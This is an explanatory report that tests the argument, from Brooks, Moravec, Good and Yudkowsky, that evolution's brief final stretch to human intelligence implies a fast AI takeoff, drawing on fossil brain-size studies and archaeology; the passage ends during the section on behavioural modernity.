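# How long evolution took to produce human intelligence, and whether the last steps could happen quickly

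## What is the claim, and what timescale does it rest on?

Human intelligence appeared late in the history of life. Single-celled organisms have lived on Earth for about four billion years, animals with nervous systems for about 600 million, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that because evolution took billions of years to produce an ape and only a few million more to get from ape to human, the last steps to high intelligence must be easy once the earlier ones are in place. If so, engineers who had built a machine with the abilities of a small animal might quickly reach the human level and go far beyond it. AI researchers use the term "fast takeoff" for a rise that is abrupt compared with earlier progress.

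The process behind the record is natural selection. Individuals differ in traits that they pass on to their offspring. Those whose traits help them survive and reproduce leave more descendants, so the helpful traits become common over many generations. Selection doesn't favor a trait because it will be useful later, so every intermediate form had to be able to survive and reproduce in its own time.

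A hominin is any species on the human side of the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, including modern humans, Neanderthals and the much older, small-brained *Australopithecus*. In this report, "the final stretch" means the time from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens*.

### The timeline

The table gives a working date for each milestone and a range that covers most current estimates. Each interval runs from the event in its row to the event in the next row, and its share is calculated out of four billion years.

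| Event | Working date (years ago) | How firm the date is | Time to the next event | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 4 billion | Widely accepted fossils reach about 3.5 billion; some genetic estimates exceed 4.2 billion | 2.3 billion | 57.5% |
| Complex cells (with a nucleus) | 1.7 billion | Oldest widely accepted fossils 1.6–1.7 billion; some genetic estimates exceed 2 billion | 1.1 billion | 27.5% |
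| Nervous systems | 600 million | Indirect evidence only; roughly 550–700 million | 380 million | 9.5% |
| Mammals | 220 million | 170–225 million, depending on which fossils count as mammals | 150 million | 3.75% |
| Primates | 70 million | Undisputed fossils about 56 million; genetic estimates up to about 85 million | 63.5 million | 1.6% |
| Human–chimpanzee split | 6.5 million | About 5–10 million; six to seven is the usual figure | 3.7 million | 0.09% |
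| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 2–2.8 million, depending on how one classifies the oldest fragments | 2.5 million | 0.06% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | About 230,000–350,000 | 288,500 | 0.007% |
| Farming | 11,500 | About 10,000–12,000 for the earliest centres | 6,200 | 0.00016% |
| Writing | 5,300 | About 5,000–5,400, in Mesopotamia | 4,900 | 0.00012% |
| Modern science | 400 | A convention; historians start it anywhere from 1543 to 1687 | 400 (to the present) | 0.00001% |

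On these figures, 85% of the time had passed before any animal had a nerve cell. The final stretch of 6.2 million years is about 0.16% of the whole, and no likely revision of the dates would make it a large fraction. The share is 0.11% with the most recent plausible split and the earliest plausible origin of life, and 0.28% with the earliest split and the most recent origin.

The choice of starting point matters much more. The same 6.2 million years are about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems and about 9% of the time since the first primates. Four billion years is a fair timescale for judging how much a human mind adds to a bacterium. To judge how much it adds to a monkey's mind, we should start with the first primates, and the last step then takes up a small but not negligible part of the time.

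### Where the dates come from

Geologists date ancient rocks by radioactive decay. Zircon, a mineral that crystallises in magma, takes in uranium but almost no lead, so nearly all the lead in an old crystal comes from uranium that decayed after the crystal formed. If the crystal holds D atoms of that lead for every P atoms of uranium, its age is t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P), where λ is the decay rate. Half of any quantity of uranium-238 decays in about 4.5 billion years, so it is useful for dating the oldest rocks. For hominin sites in East Africa, geologists more often use the decay of potassium to argon in volcanic ash, and for organic remains younger than about 50,000 years they use radiocarbon. They can rarely date an old fossil directly, so they date the ash above and below it, and the fossil's age lies in between.

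A fossil gives only a minimum age for its group, because earlier members may have left no fossils, or none that anyone has found. Biologists therefore also use molecular clocks. After two lineages separate, each accumulates mutations independently. If their DNA differs at a proportion d of positions, and each lineage accumulates mutations at a rate of μ per position per year, they separated about T = d/(2μ) years ago. The rate is doubled because both lineages have been changing.

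The estimated date of the human–chimpanzee split depends heavily on μ. The two species differ at about 1.2% of the positions where biologists can line up their DNA. A rate of one mutation per billion positions per year, close to what older studies obtained by calibrating against fossils, gives 0.012 / (2 × 10⁻⁹), or six million years. Geneticists who compare the DNA of living parents and children find a rate about half as high, which gives twelve million. Both calculations estimate the average split in the DNA, which is older than the species split because the ancestral population already contained variants that had begun to diverge, perhaps some millions of years earlier. The mutation rate has probably also slowed in the ape lineage. These complications are why published estimates range from about five to ten million years, and why researchers are interested in fossils such as *Sahelanthropus*,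 a possible hominin from Chad about seven million years old.

### What is being timed

The popular form of the argument starts with cavemen and ends with Einstein, and both terms need defining. "Cavemen" here means *Homo sapiens* before farming, from about 300,000 to about 11,500 years ago. Few of them lived mainly in caves, but the label stuck because caves preserve bones, hearths and paintings that would be destroyed in the open. They belonged to our own species, so they come at the end of the final stretch, not at its beginning.

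Exceptional individuals are people at the top of the human range of ability. The usual examples are Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, and Isaac Newton was a common example earlier. The time from the first *Homo sapiens* to Einstein is at most 0.0075% of the history of life. Even this figure overstates the gap in one respect, because no evolutionary time separates Einstein from the billions of people of ordinary ability who lived in his century. The phrase "from cavemen to Einstein" therefore combines a comparison between people of different periods with one between people alive at the same time.

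The last rows of the table differ in kind from the rest. Farming, writing and science are products of cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and technique over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. People could learn to write from a teacher, without any further evolution of the brain. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Escape Velocity*, made the same distinction by comparing a stone axe with a microprocessor. In his account, more than a million years of biological evolution adapted people to the world of the axe, and culture then produced the world of the microprocessor much too fast for human biology to keep up. The intervals in the two parts of the table therefore measure different processes, and treating them as a single series requires some justification.

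### Brooks: reason is simple once the body works

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed the dates at which major groups of organisms appeared, followed by those of farming, writing and the expert knowledge of the last few hundred years. He concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason must all be fairly simple once a creature can move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to stay alive and reproduce. He reasoned that moving and sensing were the hard part because they took most of evolutionary history to develop.

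Several of his dates have since moved, and a few were out of line even then.

| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Current estimate (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion | 3.5–4.2 billion |
| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million | About 520 million |
| Insects | 450 million | About 410 million from fossils, up to 480 million from genes |
| Reptiles | 370 million | About 320 million from skeletons, perhaps 355 million from footprints |
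| Dinosaurs | 330 million | 230–245 million |
| Mammals | 250 million | 170–225 million |
| Primates | 120 million | 56–85 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | Roughly unchanged |
| Humans "in roughly his present form" | 2.5 million | 2.8 million for the genus *Homo*, 300,000 for *Homo sapiens* |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 | About 5,300 |

Most of the corrections support his argument. Dinosaurs, mammals and primates all appeared later than he thought, which leaves less time for the later stages. The date for humans makes the largest difference. The creatures of 2.5 million years ago walked upright and some made stone tools, but their brains were less than half the size of a modern one, and few anthropologists would now say they had the present human form. Counting from the appearance of *Homo sapiens* instead reduces the human share of life's history from about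 0.07% to less than 0.01%.

Brooks wanted the list for a dispute about where AI researchers should put their effort. Most of the field then worked on symbolic reasoning, in which programs deduced what to do from an explicit description of the world. Jordanous (2020) recounts in *Intelligence Without Representation: A historical perspective* that Brooks thought human-level intelligence was too complex and too little understood to divide into the right pieces. He compared his colleagues to aircraft builders of the 1890s who travelled forward in time for one ride in a modern airliner, then went home and copied what they had seen without the basic knowledge behind it. His own robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, with no central controller. One of them, Herbert, roamed the laboratory picking up drink cans while people walked about in its way.

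Jordanous reports the evolutionary argument as a contrast between 5,000 years to develop writing and 3.5 billion to develop the essence of being and reacting. But Brooks's figure for writing is how long ago it began, not how long it took to develop. People had the brains for writing for well over 200,000 years before it began in Mesopotamia. A late arrival can mean that a step was quick, but it can equally mean that the step was long delayed by the lack of something else, such as towns with grain to count.

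Brooks argues for working on perception and movement first and reasoning afterwards, and he judges that the later work would be easier. His argument doesn't require the last steps to happen quickly. Whether AI then developed in that order is a question about the history of the field.

### Moravec: an old skill, a new trick, and a rate

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University put numbers on the timescale. He started from the pattern now called Moravec's paradox, in which computers do well at things that adults find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and badly at things that a toddler does without thinking. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the explanation he gave in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how the world works, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer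 on top that depends on them. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

That passage contains two claims. The first, which Brooks also makes, is that the abilities that evolved late were easy to evolve once the older ones existed. The second is that humans are probably bad at these late abilities, because selection has had little time to improve them, so the human level is a low bar for a machine. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec wrote that when a person does long arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems strain to process about one digit a second. The same neurons, rewired into arithmetic circuits, would outcompute an early computer a millionfold, he wrote. On this view, machines beat people at sums early because people are so bad at them.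 The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since humans might be poor at abstract thought even if it had been very hard to evolve.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimates that engineering is ten million times faster than evolution, because computer memory grew in a decade about as much as nervous systems had grown in a hundred million years. He compared the largest nervous systems known from each geological period with the memory of large computers, counting one bit as one neuron. Worms with a few hundred neurons lived over 570 million years ago, and machines with a few hundred bits date from around 1940. The earliest vertebrates, with perhaps 100,000 neurons, appeared about 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. Amphibians with a few million neurons appeared 370 million years ago, and computers had millions of bits by 1965. The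 comparison continues through small mammals and apes to humans, who he estimated have 100 billion neurons (the current estimate is about 86 billion).

This is weak evidence about intelligence, as Moravec partly conceded. He noted that the matching of bits to neurons is arbitrary, although shifting it doesn't change the slope. But the slope measures growth in storage. The human entry in his series corresponds to 12.5 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop now has more than that without being more intelligent as a result.

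Moravec's 2003 article bases a version of the argument on what machines could do. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals as capable as a guppy perhaps 200 million years after that. Robots made similar progress in about 20 years. Moravec explicitly assumed that evolutionary time is a rough guide to engineering difficulty. On that assumption, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry should take about 35 years at the same pace, which pointed to the late 2030s. His separate estimate, based on the growth of computing power, was 20 or 30 years.

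The same rate of ten million years of evolution per year of engineering also shows where the idea of a final rush comes from. At that rate, getting from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens* takes between seven and eight months, and the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* take eleven days. Researchers who had taken half a century to get from a worm to an ape would have very little time to study the stages between ape and modern human.

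But the rate rests on a single comparison, with the guppy, and that comparison is imprecise. In his 2000 article, Moravec had compared the first computer-controlled robots, from around 1970, with the animals of 550 million years ago, and a robot of 2000 with the guppy. By that comparison, robots covered the same evolutionary span in 30 years, and at that pace the rest would take a little over 50 years. His shorter-term forecasts changed too. In 2000 he expected robots as intelligent as a lizard perhaps by 2010, but three years later he put the date at perhaps 2020.

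Moravec also held that machines would pass the same landmarks in the same sequence. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he matched machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected reptile-like machines after a thousandfold gain in computing power. The 2000 article adds a mouse-like and then a monkey-like generation. He reasoned that animal intelligence grew in small steps, each of which produced a working animal, so engineers who follow those steps know their order and how far apart they are, and need no great theoretical insight.

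### Lizards, Newton, Cro-Magnons and Einstein

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the complete inference before either roboticist, in a 1962 essay on the social implications of AI. Good (1962) observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one could probably build the baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a better one.

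Good's figure of a million years is loose, too short for the genus *Homo* and too long for *Homo sapiens*, but his argument does not depend on a more accurate one. How he got from lizard to baby deserves more attention. He wrote that a small lizard is handicapped by a small brain, and he saw the later stages largely as a matter of adding more of something that engineers would already know how to make.

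Good also estimated a date and a cost. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes Good's guess that it would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 Good had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years. The missed date is evidence against his estimate of how soon someone would build the lizard, but it doesn't settle what would happen after that, which is the part of the argument at issue here.

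A better-known paper of Good's, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reaches the same conclusion with a different cost estimate. In it, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent.

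Cavemen were part of the argument by 1998, in an exchange on an internet mailing list between Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that evolution goes through long stable periods and sudden leaps, and gave the Cro-Magnons, early *Homo sapiens* in Europe, as an example. He wrote that their rise "was a very sharp event".

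Hanson replied that such breakthroughs were quick only compared with a million years, and that the rate of growth had jumped, not the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because evolution had sharply raised intelligence, which had then sped up the growth of culture and population. In the same message he denied that his forecast for AI rested on the analogy, since evolution improves brains from outside, while a self-improving program would work on itself.

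The version most readers now meet uses Einstein instead of Newton. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) relays it from Yudkowsky. According to this argument, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether measured by the evolutionary work that produced them, numbers of neurons or brain structure. People tend to picture the two gaps as about equal. It would follow that a forecast with AI at mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, average human level in 2040 and Einstein's level in 2050 puts the last two stages much too far apart. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* considers the same reasoning. It accepts that all human brains are closely alike, but rejects the inference that a machine would therefore cross the human range almost instantly.

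### Four premises

These versions use different animals and geniuses as examples, but each needs the same four statements to infer a fast takeoff from the evolutionary record.

1. Shortness: the final stretch was short compared with what came before it.
2. Ease: it was short because the steps in it were easy, given what evolution had already produced.
3. Transfer: what was easy for evolution is easy for engineers.
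4. Order: engineers will meet the steps in roughly the order in which evolution took them.

For the biological part of the record, the dates are good enough to judge whether the last steps took a short time, though the answer depends on the starting point. The dates don't show why the interval was short. The steps might have been easy, but the cause might also have been strong selection, luck, or a change in surroundings that made a large brain a net advantage for the first time. Brooks inferred in a single sentence that the steps were easy because they were quick. That inference works only if "easy" means that once the earlier components existed, the remaining steps were likely to follow soon.

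Of the four writers, only Moravec states the transfer premise explicitly, and he makes it conditional ("if we accept"). Good switches mid-argument from years of evolution to pounds and dollars. That switch is not obviously justified. Evolution had to keep every intermediate creature alive, grow each brain from a single cell using the proteins available, and power it with food. An engineer has none of those constraints but has several others, so a step that was easy for evolution could be hard for an engineer, or the reverse.

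A sudden finish depends on the order of the steps, because the quick ones must still remain when the slow ones are done. If engineers built language and mathematics first and left the dexterity of a squirrel until last, the end of the work would be the slowest part, even if each step took the same share of the total time as it did in evolution.

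## How fast did the human brain grow?

Brain size is the trait connected with intelligence that anthropologists can trace most easily through the final stretch, so it can help show how fast change happened during it. Because brains rot, anthropologists measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. They either make a cast of the space, called an endocast, and measure how much water it displaces, or reconstruct the space on a computer from a CT scan.

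The volumes below come from Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The dates are approximate.

| Species | When it lived (years ago) | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | | 1 |
| *Australopithecus anamensis* | 4.2–3.8 million | 370 | | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
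| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3–2 million | 461 | 400–560 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.6 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 1.9–1.4 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.7 million–110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
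| *Homo sapiens* before farming | 300,000–11,500 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 465–560 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 | 426 | | 1 |

A chimpanzee's brain averages about 405 ml. The few skulls available from the first three million years of the final stretch therefore show brains no larger than an ape's, and those of *Australopithecus* were only slightly larger. Nearly all the growth took place in the last two to two and a half million years.

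Several of these averages depend on a handful of damaged skulls, and the results also vary with the method of measurement. One *Homo erectus* skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by scan, a difference of 10%. Estimates vary even for modern humans. Tattersall gives a mean of 1,330 ml, while the weights of 906 brains from a nineteenth-century study convert to 1,244 ml, partly because the weights exclude the fluid and membranes around the brain.

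### Steady growth, jumps or acceleration

Average brain size might have risen because brains grew within each species, or because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones while each species kept roughly the same brain size. Biologists call a pattern of long stability broken by short bursts of change "punctuated equilibrium". Researchers usually compare logarithms of volume, so that a given percentage increase counts the same at any size. Growth at a steady percentage rate looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph, because 50% of a large brain is more than 50% of a small one.

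In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), Du, Zipkin and colleagues studied skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* gives the number of skulls as 94. The researchers averaged the brain volumes over intervals of 200,000 years and fitted six models. Brain size changed at random in one model, varied around a fixed value in another, and changed at random with a consistent upward bias in a third, which they call gradualism. The other three started with a stable period and then switched to a new stable level, random change or gradual growth. Gradualism fitted best by a wide margin, even with a penalty for extra parameters, and explained about 68% of the variation.

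They then divided each rise in average brain size into growth within surviving lineages, the arrival of larger-brained lineages and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase if they sorted the fossils into few species and 64% if they sorted them into many. The rest came mostly from the arrival of *Homo* about two million years ago and the later disappearance of *Australopithecus* and its heavy-jawed relative *Paranthropus*.

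The palaeontologist Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged the data of fourteen earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls. He examined how the difference between two skulls depends on the time between them. If a lineage changes steadily, the difference grows in proportion to the time. If it wanders at random, the difference grows with the square root of the time, and if it is stable, the difference hardly grows at all. With the skulls grouped by intervals of 100,000 years, he found four phases:

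- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million
- little change from 1.5 million to 700,000
- growth from 700,000 to about 10,000

The boundaries between the phases are blurred, and the phases' labels depend on the width of the intervals. With 50,000-year intervals, Gingerich could not distinguish the two growth phases from random change. With 200,000-year intervals, he could distinguish the growth phases from random change but not the stable ones. He chose 100,000 years because the skulls are dated about that precisely. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a review of explanations for human evolution, still relies on his four phases.

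In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied brain size relative to body mass, using 285 skulls and a statistical model that accounted for how the species were related. They separated the effect of a species' average date from the effect of how much earlier or later than that average each individual lived. Relative brain size increased over time within species, but a species' average date had no significant effect of its own. The increase within species was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

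Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) also found evidence for acceleration in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, where models with acceleration fitted relative brain size better than a steady trend did. Shultz and Maslin (2013), in *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses*, instead describe a gradual trend with large steps at about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier step, an increase of 80%, came with the appearance of *Homo erectus*. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports a sharp upturn in relative brain size when *Homo* appeared, about 2.5 million years ago.

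Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of data. Du and colleagues included *Paranthropus* and stopped 500,000 years ago, which excludes most of Gingerich's last growth phase. Gingerich left *Paranthropus* out and continued almost to the present. Du and colleagues found that gradualism did better than the alternatives they tested, but none of their six models had two separate periods of growth, so they did not test it against Gingerich's four phases. The two studies do conflict over the period between 1.1 million and 800,000 years ago, when Du and colleagues found growth within lineages and Gingerich found little change.

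Püschel and colleagues accounted for body mass, so a species whose brains and bodies grew together would show much less growth in their data than in Gingerich's. The body masses they used are uncertain, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate, and the researchers assigned each of these a value drawn at random from the range for its species, or for similar members of that species. A different method of estimating the missing masses gave much the same result.

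The classification of the fossils is a more basic problem. Tattersall argues that anthropologists have squeezed too many fossils into too few species because they expect a single line of descent. If one named species is really two in succession, the replacement of one by the other will look like growth within a species. The gap between 64% and 88% gives some idea of how much this matters. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and still found growth within species. But all these studies use largely the same skulls, so they don't confirm one another independently. Growth within species probably accounts for most of the enlargement, but it is much less certain whether that growth paused for 800,000 years or merely slowed.

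### How the rate compares with natural selection today

Two million years ago, a typical early *Homo* had an endocranial volume of about 609 ml, and *Homo sapiens* before farming averaged 1,499 ml. With 25 years to a generation, the growth took 80,000 generations, and the average rate was

r = ln(1,499/609) / 80,000 ≈ 0.000011,

or 0.0011% per generation. In absolute terms that is about a hundredth of a millilitre, a fifth of a drop of water. Gingerich's regression through all his skulls gives almost the same rate.

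Biologists can estimate how fast selection could have changed brain size with a simple equation:

proportional change per generation = e × β.

Here e is the evolvability, a trait's heritable variance divided by the square of its mean. β is the selection gradient, the percentage gain in reproductive success with a 1% increase in the trait. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, use an evolvability of 0.009 for human brain size. Du and colleagues cite a median selection gradient of 0.28 from field studies that account for correlated traits.

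Multiplying the two gives growth of 0.25% per generation, more than 200 times the average rate in the fossils. At that pace, the whole increase from early *Homo* to *Homo sapiens* would have taken about 360 generations, or 9,000 years. Probably no population could keep this up, because selection uses up heritable variation faster than mutation restores it, and larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous. But the calculation shows that the fossil rate was very slow compared with the rates selection can produce in living populations.

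The same equation gives the average strength of selection needed to explain the fossil record. Dividing 0.000011 by 0.009 gives a gradient of about 0.001. People with brains 10% larger than average would have needed only about one extra surviving child for every 8,000. Roseman and Auerbach report a gradient of 0.01 for the long-term trend, but their own inputs give about a tenth of that.

Du and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found that brains usually grew more slowly than they would have under steady selection of typical strength. They calculated that such selection would enlarge brains by 20% in 300,000 years, and that growth within lineages exceeded this only between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago. But they used an evolvability of 0.00006, which is 150 times lower than Roseman and Auerbach's figure and looks much too small. The standard deviation of brain size in living people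 is about 10% of the mean, so the total variance on this scale is about 0.01, and an evolvability of 0.00006 would mean that less than 1% of the variation is heritable. Using the higher figure strengthens their conclusion, because selection could then produce the same 20% increase in about 75 generations.

Random drift, the chance fluctuation of traits in a finite population, is unlikely to explain the growth by itself. Roseman and Auerbach calculated how far brain size would drift in a population with 5,000 effective breeders over 74,000 generations. Drift would typically change brain size by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and the observed change was 3.4 times as large on a logarithmic scale. Under a second model, which includes new mutations, the growth is less exceptional but still statistically significant.

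Du and colleagues suggest that the best brain size for survival and reproduction rose slowly and irregularly. Populations could adapt to each new optimum quickly and then stay there until conditions changed again. If so, the rate of enlargement depended on when a larger brain was a net advantage, and a shortage of heritable variation rarely limited it. This applies only to brain volume, since changes in the brain's wiring might have needed rarer mutations.

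Gingerich also extrapolated from the whole set of differences between skulls to estimate a rate for single generations. He got 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which matches the median of 814 measurements from modern field studies. For brain size, this would be 1.5% per generation. The estimate is weak evidence that brains ever grew that fast, because it counts decreases as well as increases, and some of the difference between two skulls is ordinary variation between individuals. When Gingerich averaged the skulls over 100,000-year intervals, the estimate fell to 0.009 standard deviations per generation.

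### Organisation changed later than size

An endocast preserves the shape of the brain and faint impressions of its surface folds. Anthropologists look closely at the lower part of the frontal lobe, which includes Broca's area, a region involved in speech. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) describes the difference they look for between humans and other apes. In other apes, a groove called the fronto-orbital sulcus usually separates the two parts of this region. In humans, the front of the brain has expanded and pushed the region down and back, leaving a different pattern of grooves.

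In *The primitive brain of early Homo*, Ponce de León and colleagues (2021) concluded that the human arrangement of the frontal lobes arose after the first members of *Homo*, later than anthropologists had long thought. They compared endocasts from Africa, Southeast Asia and Dmanisi in Georgia, where hominins lived about 1.8 million years ago. The Dmanisi hominins and the earliest African *Homo* still had ape-like frontal lobes, while African fossils younger than 1.5 million years had the human arrangement. *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora* supports the later date with a well-preserved Kenyan endocast from about 1.9 million years ago, which also has the primitive pattern.

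The Dmanisi skulls average 640 ml, well above *Australopithecus*, so brains had begun to grow before this part of the frontal lobe changed. Researchers disagree about how to interpret individual grooves, however. Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, identified a human-like groove higher on the frontal lobe in *Australopithecus*, which would mean that some reorganisation preceded most of the growth in size. Both findings could be right, since different parts of the frontal lobe may have changed at different times.

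The rounded shape of the modern brain came much later. Neanderthals and other archaic humans had long, low braincases, whereas living people have nearly spherical ones. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) analysed endocasts of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens*. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, already had brain volumes within the modern range, but brain shape changed gradually and reached its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. *From fossils to mind*, a review of research on fossil brains, reports that only fossils younger than 35,000 years fall within the range of shapes found in living people.

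The brain therefore became rounder during the last few percent of the final stretch, without a comparable increase in volume. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* traces the rounder shape to the first year after birth, when regions at the top and back of the human brain expand in a way that a chimpanzee's do not. So early brain development probably changed, but we can't tell from the shape how this affected thought. Archaeological evidence is needed to determine whether behaviour changed at the same time.

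### Neanderthals and the small-brained exceptions

Neanderthal brains reached an average of 1,415 ml on a separate branch. If the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had a brain the size of *Homo heidelbergensis*'s, about 1,227 ml, then brain size grew by about 15% on the Neanderthal branch and about 22% on ours. Tattersall counts at least three lineages of *Homo* in which brains grew independently.

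Brains grew larger in more than one hominin lineage, which is evidence that further enlargement was likely once hominins had reached a certain point. This gives some support to the idea that the late steps were easy. But these lineages were close relatives with similar bodies and ways of life, and Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens*, so they provide much weaker evidence than several independent cases starting from different animals would.

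Tattersall infers from the parallel growth that its cause must have operated across all the periods, regions and environments in which hominins lived. He also doubts that social interactions among hominins drove the enlargement, because he thinks the growth was too episodic and irregular. The strength of that objection depends on the shape of the growth curve, which is still unsettled.

Other hominins kept small brains or evolved them again. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, and had a brain only slightly larger than *Australopithecus*'s. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives its brain volume as 465–610 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall with a brain of around 430 ml, survived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its ancestors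 may have been small-brained early *Homo*, or *Homo erectus* whose bodies and brains shrank on the island.

These species show that brain growth was not inevitable even within *Homo*. Gingerich plotted both species but left them out of his calculations because he was studying the lineage that led to modern humans. That is reasonable for his purpose, but an upward trend is easier to find when you trace only the ancestors of the largest-brained survivor than when you follow every branch.

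### What volume says about ability

The difference in size between an ape's brain and a human's is large enough to matter. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a lineage that tripled its brain size probably gained something that made up for this. Volume is much less informative about smaller differences. Living people have a mean brain volume of 1,244 ml with a standard deviation of 10%, so about 95% of them have brains between roughly 1,000 and 1,500 ml. That spread is about as large as the difference between the average brain volumes of Asian *Homo erectus* and pre-farming *Homo sapiens*, yet people at both ends of it can speak, read and teach their children.

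Dividing brain size by the size expected for the animal's body helps compare species, but it introduces errors. Few fossil skulls are found with enough of the skeleton to estimate body mass reliably, and the result depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected size. An endocast also can't show how densely the neurons were packed or how they were connected. Tattersall points out that australopiths were probably making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, with no clear increase in brain size at that time or soon after.

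Growth in brain volume also doesn't prove that selection favoured larger brains for the sake of intelligence. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model in which brains reach human size without any direct selection for brain size. They grow because the genes involved also affect the development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovary. This link arises when individuals face a challenging environment and can build on skills that others have accumulated. The model shows only that brains could have grown this way, but fossil brain volumes alone can't rule it out.

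Most recently, human brains have shrunk. Tattersall's average brain volume for living people is 11% below his average for *Homo sapiens* before farming. These averages come from more than 500 modern skulls but only 29 fossils, so the exact size of the decrease is uncertain, and Gingerich calls it slight. Either way, growth in brain volume can't explain farming, writing or science.

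## Did modern human behaviour appear suddenly?

Human brains had reached their modern volume by about 300,000 years ago, but most of the carved figures, musical instruments and paintings that survive from the Stone Age are less than 50,000 years old. Archaeologists call the habits behind such objects "behavioural modernity". Their definitions differ, but usually include art, ornaments, tools made of several parts, long-distance exchange and the ability to live in almost any climate.

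The timing of these habits matters to the argument that the last steps were easy. If a single mutation turned people with large brains but limited minds into artists and inventors 50,000 years ago, a tiny genetic change had an enormous effect, and engineers might come across a similar change. If the habits accumulated over several hundred thousand years, the record contains no such step.

### The case for a leap 50,000 years ago

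McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, reject the "human revolution" model. In this model, modern behaviour arose suddenly and almost simultaneously across the Old World 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, perhaps because the brain was reorganised and language began.

The American archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation in Africa about 50,000 years ago changed the wiring of the brain, probably making fully modern language possible, and that its carriers then spread through Eurasia and replaced the Neanderthals. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout quotes the archaeological argument for this date, which is that although everyone before 11,000 years ago lived mainly by hunting and gathering, only remains younger than 40,000 years regularly imply the ingenuity, social life and ideas of historic hunter-gatherers.

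The best-known evidence comes from Europe. The Lion-man, an ivory figure from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany, and flutes from nearby caves are about 40,000 years old. In Africa, people at Enkapune Ya Muto in Kenya made beads from ostrich eggshell at about the same time.

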